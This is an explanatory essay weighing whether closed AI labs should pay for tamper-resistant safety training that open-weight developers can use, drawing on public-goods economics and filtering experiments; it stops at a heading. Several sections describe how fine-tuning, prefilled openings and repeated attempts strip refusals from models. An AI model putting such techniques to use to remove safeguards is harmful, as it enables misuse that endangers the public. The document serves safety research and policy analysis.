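# Should closed AI labs fund durable safety training for open-weight developers to use?

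## Open weights, removable safety training and public goods

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Once the model is released, its developer cannot control the copies, and anyone who has one can train it further, including to remove its safety behaviour. Researchers are looking for kinds of safety training that survive this. Developers who publish their weights need the results, but much of the money and expertise in AI safety is in closed labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep their main models on their own servers and protect them by other means. One proposal is that the closed labs should fund the research anyway and give the results away.

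### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The weights are set by training, most of which is pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. It gets most of its knowledge from that text, including anything the text contained about pathogens or malware. The developer then trains it on example answers that people wrote and rewards it for answers that people prefer. This much shorter stage makes the model a helpful assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests.

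Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, and it is a main reason people want open weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of adapting a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, because it adjusts the weights to fit whatever examples it receives, whether those are contracts or answers to questions about explosives.

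Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Anyone who downloads one of these models therefore gets the weights but not what is needed to reproduce them, and cannot easily check what the developer left out of the training text.

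### Why refusals come off so easily

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered an influential explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which studied two small models of the time, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama opened its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then took the version of Llama that had no safety training, wrote "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of its answer, and let it continue. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model learns from pretraining alone that text beginning with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

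They then measured where in an answer the safety training had made a difference. For a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, they computed at each position $k$

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{aligned}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{base}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

which is the distance between the two models' predictions for the next token, given that the harmful answer has already run up to that point. Here $\pi_{aligned}$ is the safety-trained model and $\pi_{base}$ the original. The distance was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after them. Once an answer was past its opening, the safety-trained model was not much less likely than the original to continue it.

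That makes retraining quick, because little beyond the opening of an answer has to change. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two update steps and 87.9% after six. They traced the weakness to how developers train models. People who write example answers do not write ones that start to help and then refuse. When a model is instead rewarded for its own answers, and has already learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening. The training therefore almost never corrects what would follow one.

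Those models are old now. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that keeps suppressing unsafe text well past the opening tokens. But refusals are still a weak barrier in the open models people download. In mid-2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking tests on two strong Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4-Pro refused occasionally, and a few repeat attempts got past its refusals.

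Qi and colleagues call safety alignment "deep" when a model can recover after its response opens harmfully. This protects against a user who supplies that opening, but someone with the weights can do much more, including fine-tune the model. They also designed a fine-tuning procedure that limits how much the model's first output tokens can change, which helps preserve refusals, but it works only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses it. A closed lab that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can require the procedure, but a stranger with a downloaded copy will leave it out.

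For open weights, it is therefore more useful to define deep safety training more broadly, as training meant to make safe behaviour, or the absence of a dangerous ability, hard to undo. Shallow safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves its dangerous knowledge and tendencies intact.

### What a closed lab has instead

A closed lab can tolerate shallow safety training because it has two other protections. Weight security keeps outsiders from copying the model. The lab also runs deployment safeguards on its own servers: filters, monitoring and account bans. If someone gets past the model's refusals, a filter may still catch the answer, and the lab can ban the account and fix the vulnerability.

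The lab can also withdraw a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. That August it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

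Developers can ship filters with open weights, and many users will keep them, but anyone running the model can switch the filters off. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer's remaining influence is over what the weights contain on the day of release.

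Attackers could also steal closed labs' weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. After a theft, safety training would be the only remaining protection against misuse of the strongest models, so closed labs themselves have some use for durable safety training.

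### The main kinds of deep safety training

Four approaches recur in the literature.

- **Pretraining data filtering** takes dangerous material out of the text before the model learns from it, so that an attacker has to teach the subject from the beginning.
- **Tamper-resistant training** adjusts the weights so that later harmful fine-tuning works slowly or badly, often by simulating such attacks during training.
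- **Unlearning** tries to delete a particular body of knowledge from a model that already has it.
- **Early value training** uses the pretraining text to shape a model's tendencies as well as its knowledge, in the hope that good conduct goes deeper than a habit of refusing.

Filtering and unlearning limit what a model knows, while early value training shapes what it tends to do. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than filtering aimed at simple tendencies such as toxicity. In some fields, such as network security, much of the knowledge that helps intruders also helps defenders.

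None of these methods can guarantee permanent safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, measured by the examples, computing time and skill needed to restore what the developer removed. A method that raises the effort required from an afternoon's work to a serious research project would stop many people but not a well-funded state. Each method also requires its user to give up money, time, performance or customers.

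### Public goods and free riding

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if somebody can keep people from using it. These properties give four kinds of goods. The examples below come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network, an academic journal |
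| **Non-excludable** | Common good: fish in the ocean | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

A safety method can move from one category in this table to another. While a lab keeps it secret, it is a club good, because one developer's use doesn't leave less for others, but the lab decides who can use it. Once the lab publishes the method, it becomes a public good that anyone can use, including competitors and foreign companies. The chips and engineers a developer needs to apply it are still private goods, and somebody has to pay for them each time.

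Free riding means benefiting from what others pay for without contributing. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety in general. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for the others, and the market supplies too little safety. But the economist Mancur Olson observed in 1965 that a public good can still get made if one member of the group gains enough from it to pay for it regardless of what the rest do. Whether a closed lab gains that much from safer open models is disputed.

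Durable safety training involves two public goods, the published method and the protection people get when fewer downloadable models can help with an attack. Paying researchers produces the method, but people get the protection only when open-weight developers use the method in models they release.

People in this debate also use "public good" for the models themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. A few days later, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) applied the term to "safe open-weight models" because they put AI development in many hands and let outsiders inspect a developer's choices. Anthropic keeps its models closed and Thinking Machines, also an American company, publishes its own, but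 both require a model to be safe before they call it a public good. The proposal that closed labs fund deep safety training uses the term for the published methods, which are one way a developer might meet that condition. Thinking Machines calls the removal of dangerous capabilities "an active research question rather than an established solution".

### Who publishes strong weights, and how far behind they are

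By December 2026 the list of developers with capable open-weight models is long, and the strongest of them are Chinese.

| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen series |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo (December 2026) |
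| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Inkling 2 Small |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron series |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 (April 2026) |

The distinction between open and closed developers isn't sharp, because some release the weights of only some of their models. OpenAI and Google are closed labs because they keep the weights of their main models private, but both have published the weights of smaller ones. Alibaba became known for its open models, but it offers some of its larger Qwen versions only through its own service.

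Meta's Llama models were for years the best-known American open weights, but in April 2026 the company launched a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights. In August it released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters (individual weights) and a permissive licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). An open version of Muse Spark followed in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters and says its licence has "limited commercial terms" and is free for many developers. The model can run on two Apple desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training because the weights were going to be public, and in the same announcement invited developers to tune it further.

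*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures on the gap between open and closed models. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index to when the open weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out in November. By 3 December, no better open model had come out and the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model on this index, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months from January to May 2026. Estimates of six to twelve months, common in 2025, are out of date for general ability.

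The gap between open and closed models is somewhat wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models in October 2026. AISI had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

All these figures probably make the open models look a little better than they are relative to closed ones. Raschka notes that closed labs may reach a given score internally well before they release anything. Public tests may also understate the difference. In results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 on a public coding test, 77.9 to 71.3. But on Amazon's own software tasks, whose data Amazon had kept out of Ergo's training, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

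Even by the longer estimates, a downloadable model may have a dangerous ability within a year of its discovery in a closed model. Developers have to filter their data before pretraining starts, so a filtering method developed only after that discovery could come too late for the next open model, which may already be in training.

Somebody would therefore have to pay for the research before open-weight developers felt any need for it. Closed labs could do so, but they would be funding methods for their competitors' models, many of them Chinese, with no power to make anyone use the results.

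## The case that closed labs should pay for the research

The argument that closed labs should pay for the research anyway has five premises.

1. Any developer can use a published method, and one developer's use does not leave less for the others.
2. A private company that pays for the research bears the whole cost and captures little of the benefit, so private companies fund too little of it.
3. Closed labs have things that the research needs and that few others have: computing power, large training runs and expertise about threats.
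4. If someone uses an open model to do serious harm, the harm can reach anyone, including the closed labs.
5. Open-weight developers would use a method that works.

The conclusion is that closed labs should pay for the research and publish it. The argument has a self-interested version, in which the labs gain more than they spend, and a public version, in which society gains more than the research costs even if the labs lose money. Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, and premise 2 is a prediction from economic theory. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are empirical, and someone who accepts the economics can still reject the conclusion by doubting one of them.

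### Why companies underfund public goods

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson defined a collective consumption good as one that people enjoy in common, so that each person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". Murray Rothbard, who thought the idea mistaken, quotes the definition in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*.

Samuelson asked how much a society should spend on collective goods, which benefit many people at once. When people buy bread, each buyer compares the price of a loaf with what it is worth to them. For a collective good, society should compare the cost of providing a little more with the sum of what everyone gains from it. A company deciding alone counts only its own gain, so it spends too little.

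Companies usually recover the cost of research by charging for the results, and a lab could license a safety method instead of publishing it. But a fee would put off some developers, probably starting with those who care least about safety, even though serving them costs the lab nothing. The case for labs paying therefore depends on their publishing the method in enough detail to be useful. Casper and colleagues note that developers' reports on their models often omit how much data they filtered out or how much computing power the filtering took, which makes it hard to tell why filtering worked in one case and failed in another. Some omissions may be deliberate, because a precise guide to which biology papers are dangerous would also help an attacker. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive details selectively or through trusted intermediaries, though a method shared that way is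 only partly a public good.

Mancur Olson also gave an exact condition for one member of a group to pay for a public good alone. Suppose the good is worth $V$ to the whole group and costs $C$, and one member receives a fraction $F$ of the total value. If that member pays for everything, its net gain is

$$A = FV - C$$

which is positive when $F > C/V$. The member will pay alone if its share of the benefit is larger than the ratio of total cost to total benefit. Olson used the example of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. The owner of vast estates may save enough to pay for the whole campaign, and the owners of modest cottages then get their rebate for nothing.

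Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a shared benefit to pay for it alone. In an "intermediate" group no member gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes, and they may or may not reach an agreement. In a very large group one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so nobody contributes without a separate reward or penalty. The people whom a misused open model could harm form a very large group, so Olson's theory predicts that they will not fund the research voluntarily. The leading closed labs are few enough to be at least an intermediate group. Whether they are a privileged one depends on how much of the harm would fall on a single lab.

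Even a privileged group gets less of the good than it should, because the member who pays will stop when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar in return. A lab that received 5% of the benefit would stop once another dollar of research brought society less than $20, so it would pass up research that returned $10 to society for every dollar spent.

### From states to labs

In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues applied the idea of a privileged group to AI safety, with states in mind. A great power might set and enforce safety standards mainly for its own purposes, and other countries would still benefit. The government of a large country has reason to count the harm to all its citizens and companies, which is a much larger share of the worldwide total than any one company bears. Such a government can therefore meet Olson's condition more easily than a lab can.

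They also see dangers in treating safety as a global public good. Many people now hold the leading developers and states responsible for safety, and calling it everybody's concern could dilute that responsibility. Companies may also do less research if they expect to have to share their findings. Closed labs could respond to the argument that they should supply a public good by saying that everyone who benefits should help pay for it.

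The prediction that private companies underfund this work has some support. Casper and colleagues write that private incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models are "currently limited". They add that a researcher takes a large risk for a limited reward, because any safeguard will resist only some degree of tampering. This is a judgement rather than a measurement of spending, and it comes from people in the field who would like to see more of the work done. Closed labs do fund some of it voluntarily, including Anthropic's work on data filtering, so the theory explains a shortage better than a complete absence.

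### What the labs have that others lack

Pretraining data filtering is slow to test. According to Casper and colleagues, a team may learn only at the end of a long training run that its filter failed, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. They also consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Experiments on small models cannot settle that question. Casper and colleagues think the research most relevant to actual risks would test realistic changes in training data on frontier models. Few organisations can afford to train such a model twice.

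Because closed labs monitor how people use their models, they also have records of real attempts at misuse. These records should help a lab decide which knowledge to remove and which attacks to test against, and an academic group would have trouble getting such records elsewhere.

The shortage extends well beyond safety. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that frontier research has outgrown any single university, and that an independent research commons would need frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models, and companies willing to contribute. But Konwinski also expects public and philanthropic money to help fund it. A lab can lend computing time and staff to a project that somebody else pays for, so the scarcity of these resources is a stronger reason for labs to take part than for them to pay.

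Organizations outside the closed labs also have some of the inputs. Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba all train large models and release some of their weights, so they could test filtering at scale. They have the same reason as the closed labs to wait for someone else to go first. Outsiders have also done a good deal of the thinking. The survey of open problems by Casper and others has 22 authors, none of whom lists a closed lab as an employer. The main thing outsiders lack is the means to try their ideas on a model large enough to matter.

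Blomquist and colleagues give another reason to concentrate the research in a few capable teams. Some public goods are "single best-shot" goods, where one breakthrough is enough for everybody. If one lab finds a cheap way to make safety training durable, nobody else needs to rediscover it. It therefore makes sense to fund the best-equipped teams, provided the result reaches everyone who needs it.

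### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are four closed labs and that research on a method costs $20 million. If the research succeeds and every open-weight developer adopts the method, society avoids $200 million in harm. Each closed lab would have borne 5% of that harm, or $10 million.

A lab that paid for the research alone would spend $20 million to save $10 million, so it declines. In Olson's terms, the lab's share of the total benefit is 5%, while the research costs 10% of that benefit. If all four labs split the bill, each pays $5 million and saves $10 million, for a net gain of $5 million. Society gains $180 million after costs.

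The four labs still have to agree. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a small subgroup may gain enough from a good that everyone uses to pay for it, but the subgroup faces a collective action problem of its own, and resentment of the many free riders can make agreement harder. If one of the four labs drops out, the other three can pay about $6.7 million each and still gain more than they spend. The lab that dropped out still saves its $10 million without paying anything, so each lab would prefer to be the one that drops out.

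So far the example has assumed that the research works and that everybody uses it. Let *p* be the chance that the research succeeds multiplied by the share of open-weight developers that then adopt the method. The expected benefit to any group is its full benefit multiplied by *p*, while the cost stays at $20 million whatever happens. The research pays for a group when

$$p > \frac{C}{FV}$$

where *F* is now the group's combined share of the benefit.

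| Who pays the $20 million | Combined share of the benefit | Break-even value of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | 5% | None: it loses even at *p* = 1 |
| Two labs | 10% | 1.0 |
| Three labs | 15% | 0.67 |
| Four labs | 20% | 0.5 |
| Society as a whole | 100% | 0.1 |

If a project has a 70% chance of success and 70% adoption, *p* is 0.49. The four labs would spend $20 million for an expected benefit of $19.6 million, so a careful finance department would turn it down. Society's expected benefit would be $98 million. With a 50% chance of success and 40% adoption, *p* falls to 0.2. The labs' expected benefit is then $8 million and society's is $40 million, still twice the cost.

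When *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5, the research is therefore worth doing for the public, but adoption is too unlikely for the labs to recover the full cost. They might still pay for part of it. At *p* = 0.2, they could together contribute up to $8 million without losing money, and a government or foundation would have to provide the other $12 million.

The table also helps show whether an agreement among the labs would last. If *p* is 0.6, the labs gain if four share the cost, but not if only three do. If one left, the research would end for all of them, so each has a good reason to stay. But each can also threaten to leave unless the others take on some of its payment. If *p* is 0.9, three labs would continue without the fourth, so each is again tempted to leave.

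### Will the method work, and will anyone use it?

One half of *p* is the chance that the research succeeds, which depends on whether developers can make models tamper-resistant at all. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about biological weapons, treats this as the central question. A lab could spend the whole $20 million and find that they can't, or that the method withstands only a few hours of retraining.

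Open-weight developers have a strong interest in preventing a disaster, which gives them a reason to adopt durable safety training. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Can open weight models ever be safe*, warns that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse, and that one such incident could turn public opinion against open models and end openness. A developer whose whole business is open models has more to lose from that than any closed lab, and a published method spares it the cost of the research.

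But the same incident would hurt every open-weight developer, whichever model the attacker used. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave the precautions to the others, so free riding is a problem at the adoption stage too. Some customers will not want the precautions anyway. Rothbard objected to calling protection a collective want because robbers do not share it. Similarly, some people download open models to avoid restrictions, though most of them have far more innocent motives than robbers do. The record to date gives little reason to assume that adoption will be near 100%.

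Multiplying the benefit by the share of developers who adopt the method may also give too high an estimate. Besides best-shot goods, Blomquist and colleagues describe "weakest link" goods, where the least careful participant limits everyone's protection. A published method is a best-shot good, but protection against open models looks more like a weakest-link one, because an attacker can choose which model to download. If nine developers in ten adopt the method and the tenth releases an equally capable model without it, the harm averted could be far below 90%. The formula should therefore use the share of harm averted instead of the share of developers who adopt.

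### How much of the harm would reach the labs

Nobody has measured the 5% in the example, and the result depends heavily on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists hacking, harassment and terrorism among the possible uses of open models. Such attacks could hit a closed lab's offices, staff or customers. The article also reports that AI's growing skill at hacking has led to talk of a ban on open weights. A frightened legislature might write rules that bind closed models as well as open ones.

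A ban on open weights alone, however, would remove the closed labs' cheapest competitors, so an executive at a closed lab could reasonably expect some commercial benefit from a scandal over an open model. That benefit has to be subtracted from the lab's share of the harm, which might then be well below 5%. If each of the four labs bore 1%, together they would save at most $8 million, and a $20 million project would lose them money at any level of success or adoption.

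A lab's incentive to pay depends on the size of the harm as much as on the lab's share of it. Suppose the research would avert $20 billion in expected harm instead of $200 million, which is not absurd if the danger is an engineered pandemic. A lab bearing only 1% of the harm would then save $200 million if everything went well. It would gain by paying the full $20 million alone whenever *p* was above 0.1, which would make the labs a privileged group after all. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so in the worst catastrophes the labs' share would shrink as the total harm grew, and most of the damage would fall on people who own no part of any lab.

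The self-interested case is therefore strongest for harms that far exceed the cost of the research but are not so large that a company's losses stop growing with them. It probably fails for smaller harms, such as fraud and harassment.

### Does publishing cost the lab anything?

The example also leaves out any disadvantage of giving the method away. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a LessWrong essay addressed to governments, argues that there is no strategic disadvantage, because a method for keeping AI under control does not help a rival train a larger model. A country that publishes one would keep its lead while its rivals become less dangerous. In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom found the long-term effects of openness in AI hard to judge in general, but thought openness about safety measures was plausibly good both for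 people alive now and for future generations.

The LessWrong essay concedes that some methods improve safety and capability together. Blomquist and colleagues give this overlap more weight. They say developers can separate testing protocols and monitoring tools from capability work, but not reliability improvements or alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI. Durable safety training seems to be one of the easier kinds of work to separate. For example, removing virology papers from the training text makes a model worse at virology and gives a competitor no new capability.

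But a company can lose customers as well as a technical lead. If a published method made open models safe enough for banks and hospitals to use with confidence, some of those buyers might stop paying for closed models. The essay's argument about states does not cover this, and a lab would have to subtract the lost sales from its $10 million.

### Insurance against theft

A closed lab could also use the method in its own models, where built-in safety would be the only protection left if someone stole the weights. Unlike the other benefits to the lab, this one does not depend on what open-weight developers do.

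Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab puts the chance of such a theft at 2% and expects durable training to save it $500 million in liability and lost business if the theft happens. That insurance is worth $10 million. With the $10 million from safer open models added, a lab that pays alone breaks even if success and full adoption are certain. The insurance makes a bigger difference when four labs share the cost. Each pays $5 million for insurance worth $10 million if the research succeeds, so each breaks even at a 50% chance of success, even if no open-weight developers adopt the method. If half of them adopt it, a one-in-three chance of success is enough.

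These figures probably overstate the value of the insurance. A lab benefits only if it uses the method in its best models, and a model that knows no virology is less useful to a vaccine company. The thieves most likely to succeed are also those with the most resources, probably states, which could afford the data and expertise to restore what the lab had removed. Durable training would help more if the stolen weights later leaked to the public, because people with much smaller budgets could then get them.

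Insurance is also a reason to do the research but not, by itself, a reason to publish it, since a secret method would protect the lab's own weights just as well. But once the lab has the method, the $20 million is already spent, and the decision to publish depends on a much smaller sum. In the example, publishing is worth $10 million to each lab if adoption averts all the harm, and $1 million if it averts 10%. Even $1 million may well be more than it costs to write up the method and release the code. A lab that would never pay for the research for the sake of open models could still gain by publishing the results, as long as it did not lose too many customers to the safer open models that followed.

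## The case that a closed lab should spend its money elsewhere

The break-even calculations above compare paying for the research with doing nothing, but a lab has to compare it with whatever else the same researchers and computers could do. In the invented example, a lab that shares the cost with three others pays $5 million and gains $5 million after costs. If spending $5 million on monitoring its own service would gain it $15 million after costs, and it can afford only one, it should choose the monitoring.

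Deployment safeguards are probably a better use of a closed lab's money than durable safety training for open-weight models. They protect the lab's own models, which are usually the most capable available and so the most likely to have a new dangerous ability first. The lab can fix these safeguards after release and use its own traffic to see how well they work. Durable safety training would get much less attention because only other companies' models need it. No customer of the lab would complain if it failed and no product launch would depend on it, so managers would probably cut it first when computing power is short, or leave it half tested.

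Anthropic, the best-documented example, tried filtering pretraining data and published an encouraging result, but then decided not to rely on filtering as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons.

### What classifiers do for a closed lab

Anthropic's main technical safeguard against weapons misuse is a set of "constitutional classifiers", language models that monitor the inputs and outputs of its model Claude and block a narrow range of content. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company builds them. Staff write a "constitution" that distinguishes prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that involve dangerous topics but may be legitimate. A language model generates example exchanges of each kind, and the company trains the classifiers on them. When the classifiers went live with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they covered only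 biological weapons.

Anthropic designed its constitutional classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. According to the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find one, but it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version was about as robust on synthetic tests, with a 0.38% increase in refusals and a moderate amount of extra computing power.

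Classifiers are also quick to repair. When someone finds a jailbreak, a language model can write large numbers of similar attacks, and the company trains the classifier to block them. Anthropic aims to do this within days to weeks, whereas a lab that finds a gap in its data filter may have to pretrain the model again. Anthropic can also exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking, so a vaccine laboratory can get help with work that the classifiers would block for other users.

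These defences sometimes fail, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust ones. But a closed lab can respond to the failures.

### The filtering experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. They needed a classifier to score each document for harmfulness, but had no labelled documents to test one on. So they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and had a version of it without safety training write harmful ones.

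The researchers tried six kinds of classifier, from a simple search for dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier catches, and a perfect score is 1.) But running Sonnet over the whole training text would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, which scored 0.94.

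They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on the unfiltered text and one on the filtered text. To keep the comparison fair, they drew the filtered text from a larger pool, so that both models saw the same number of examples. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to weapons. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. The reported 33% reduction refers to the part of the score above chance:

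$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

The filter therefore removed a third of the dangerous knowledge the test could detect, but the model had little to begin with. Its score started just above guessing and dropped by 2.9 points, which is weak evidence of what would happen to a model that starts at expert level. The researchers also tried several cut-offs for how harmful a document had to be before they removed it, and the 33% comes from the cut-off they selected.

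At that cut-off, the researchers found no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless ability, which covered prose, computer code, mathematics, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy across cut-offs. When they added Sonnet as a second check on what the small classifier had flagged, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one, the opposite of the intended effect. They suspect this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones on which Sonnet had done so well.

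Chen and colleagues left it to future work to test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, though resistance to such fine-tuning is the property an open-weight developer needs most. Anthropic could reasonably put off the test because outsiders can't freely fine-tune Claude's weights. The omission fits the prediction that a lab will study a method only as far as its own products require.

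### Why Anthropic preferred classifiers

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had not adopted filtering against chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering has an advantage that other safeguards lack. If a model contains no useful information about weapons, neither a jailbreak nor a theft of the weights will extract any.

But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, the models' abilities in those fields changed little, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved those results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic was not convinced that the reduction in risk was worth that loss. Wei also expected the problem to get worse as models rely more on tools to do their own research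 and less on what they remember. Anthropic had tried filtering out data of that kind too, and did not find the result reassuring enough. It chose classifiers because they work against many kinds of misuse and are easy to update. Wei limited the conclusion to these weapons and thought filtering might suit subjects with few legitimate uses, such as papers on how to keep AI systems under control.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a method for removing knowledge from a model, partly supports the argument that removed knowledge can be looked up. It acknowledges that an attacker can supply the missing information when using the model, and recommends knowledge removal as one layer of defence among several.

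How much this weakens filtering depends on how much of a model's help comes from what it learned in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. The trial didn't test a filtered model with a search tool. People using one might score anywhere between those two averages, because the model would still be good at finding and explaining documents.

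A participant in an online discussion of Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had already applied some weapons filtering to Opus 4, hoping to keep it below the threshold for stronger protections, and that the model had not ended up clearly below it. A model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education make such a weapon. The system card supports the second claim, because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. The claim about filtering remains unconfirmed. Anthropic's account of the training data mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including the removal of duplicates, and its discussion of the weapons tests does not attribute any effect to a filter. This general wording reveals little, because most frontier labs do some basic filtering,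 according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Anthropic uses nearly the same words for the much later Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released with added protections against chemical and biological misuse.

### O'Brien's reply

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a filtering experiment on small open models, had much stronger results. Kyle O'Brien, who helped write it, welcomed Wei's account, which included no figures, but thought it had too little detail to settle anything. He asked how much harmless biology knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, whether the filter was a simple word list or something more careful, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

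O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had replaced the removed text with. O'Brien's team had found that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If that holds for large models, broad filtering would harm science less than Wei feared. Casper and colleagues likewise suggest that the effect of filtering may depend on how it is implemented, so one lab's disappointing attempt may be weak evidence about the method.

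O'Brien's main point was that the trade-off is open to debate only for closed models. Anthropic can weigh the loss to science against the reduction in risk because it can still use classifiers if it decides not to filter. An open-weight developer doesn't have that fallback. Until someone invents safety training that survives tampering, O'Brien argued, open models need methods that prevent them from acquiring the dangerous ability.

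Outside groups could not settle the matter themselves. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, two organisations that study open models, wanted to measure how the effects of filtering change with a model's size but lacked the computing power. Another participant in the discussion estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, and that the cost rises in proportion to both numbers. At that rate, training a model with 100 times as many parameters on 20 times as much text would cost about $40 million per run. An academic group can afford small experiments, but probably not the ones that would answer Wei. O'Brien hoped Anthropic would publish a paper if it had done this research internally.

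Wei's reasons partly apply to open models, since scientists use those too and anyone can connect them to a search engine. But an open-weight developer who rejects filtering has only shallow safety training to rely on. Anthropic's decision is therefore good evidence that a closed lab has little commercial reason to develop filtering, but it is weak evidence about how valuable filtering would be to everyone else.

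### Two models from one

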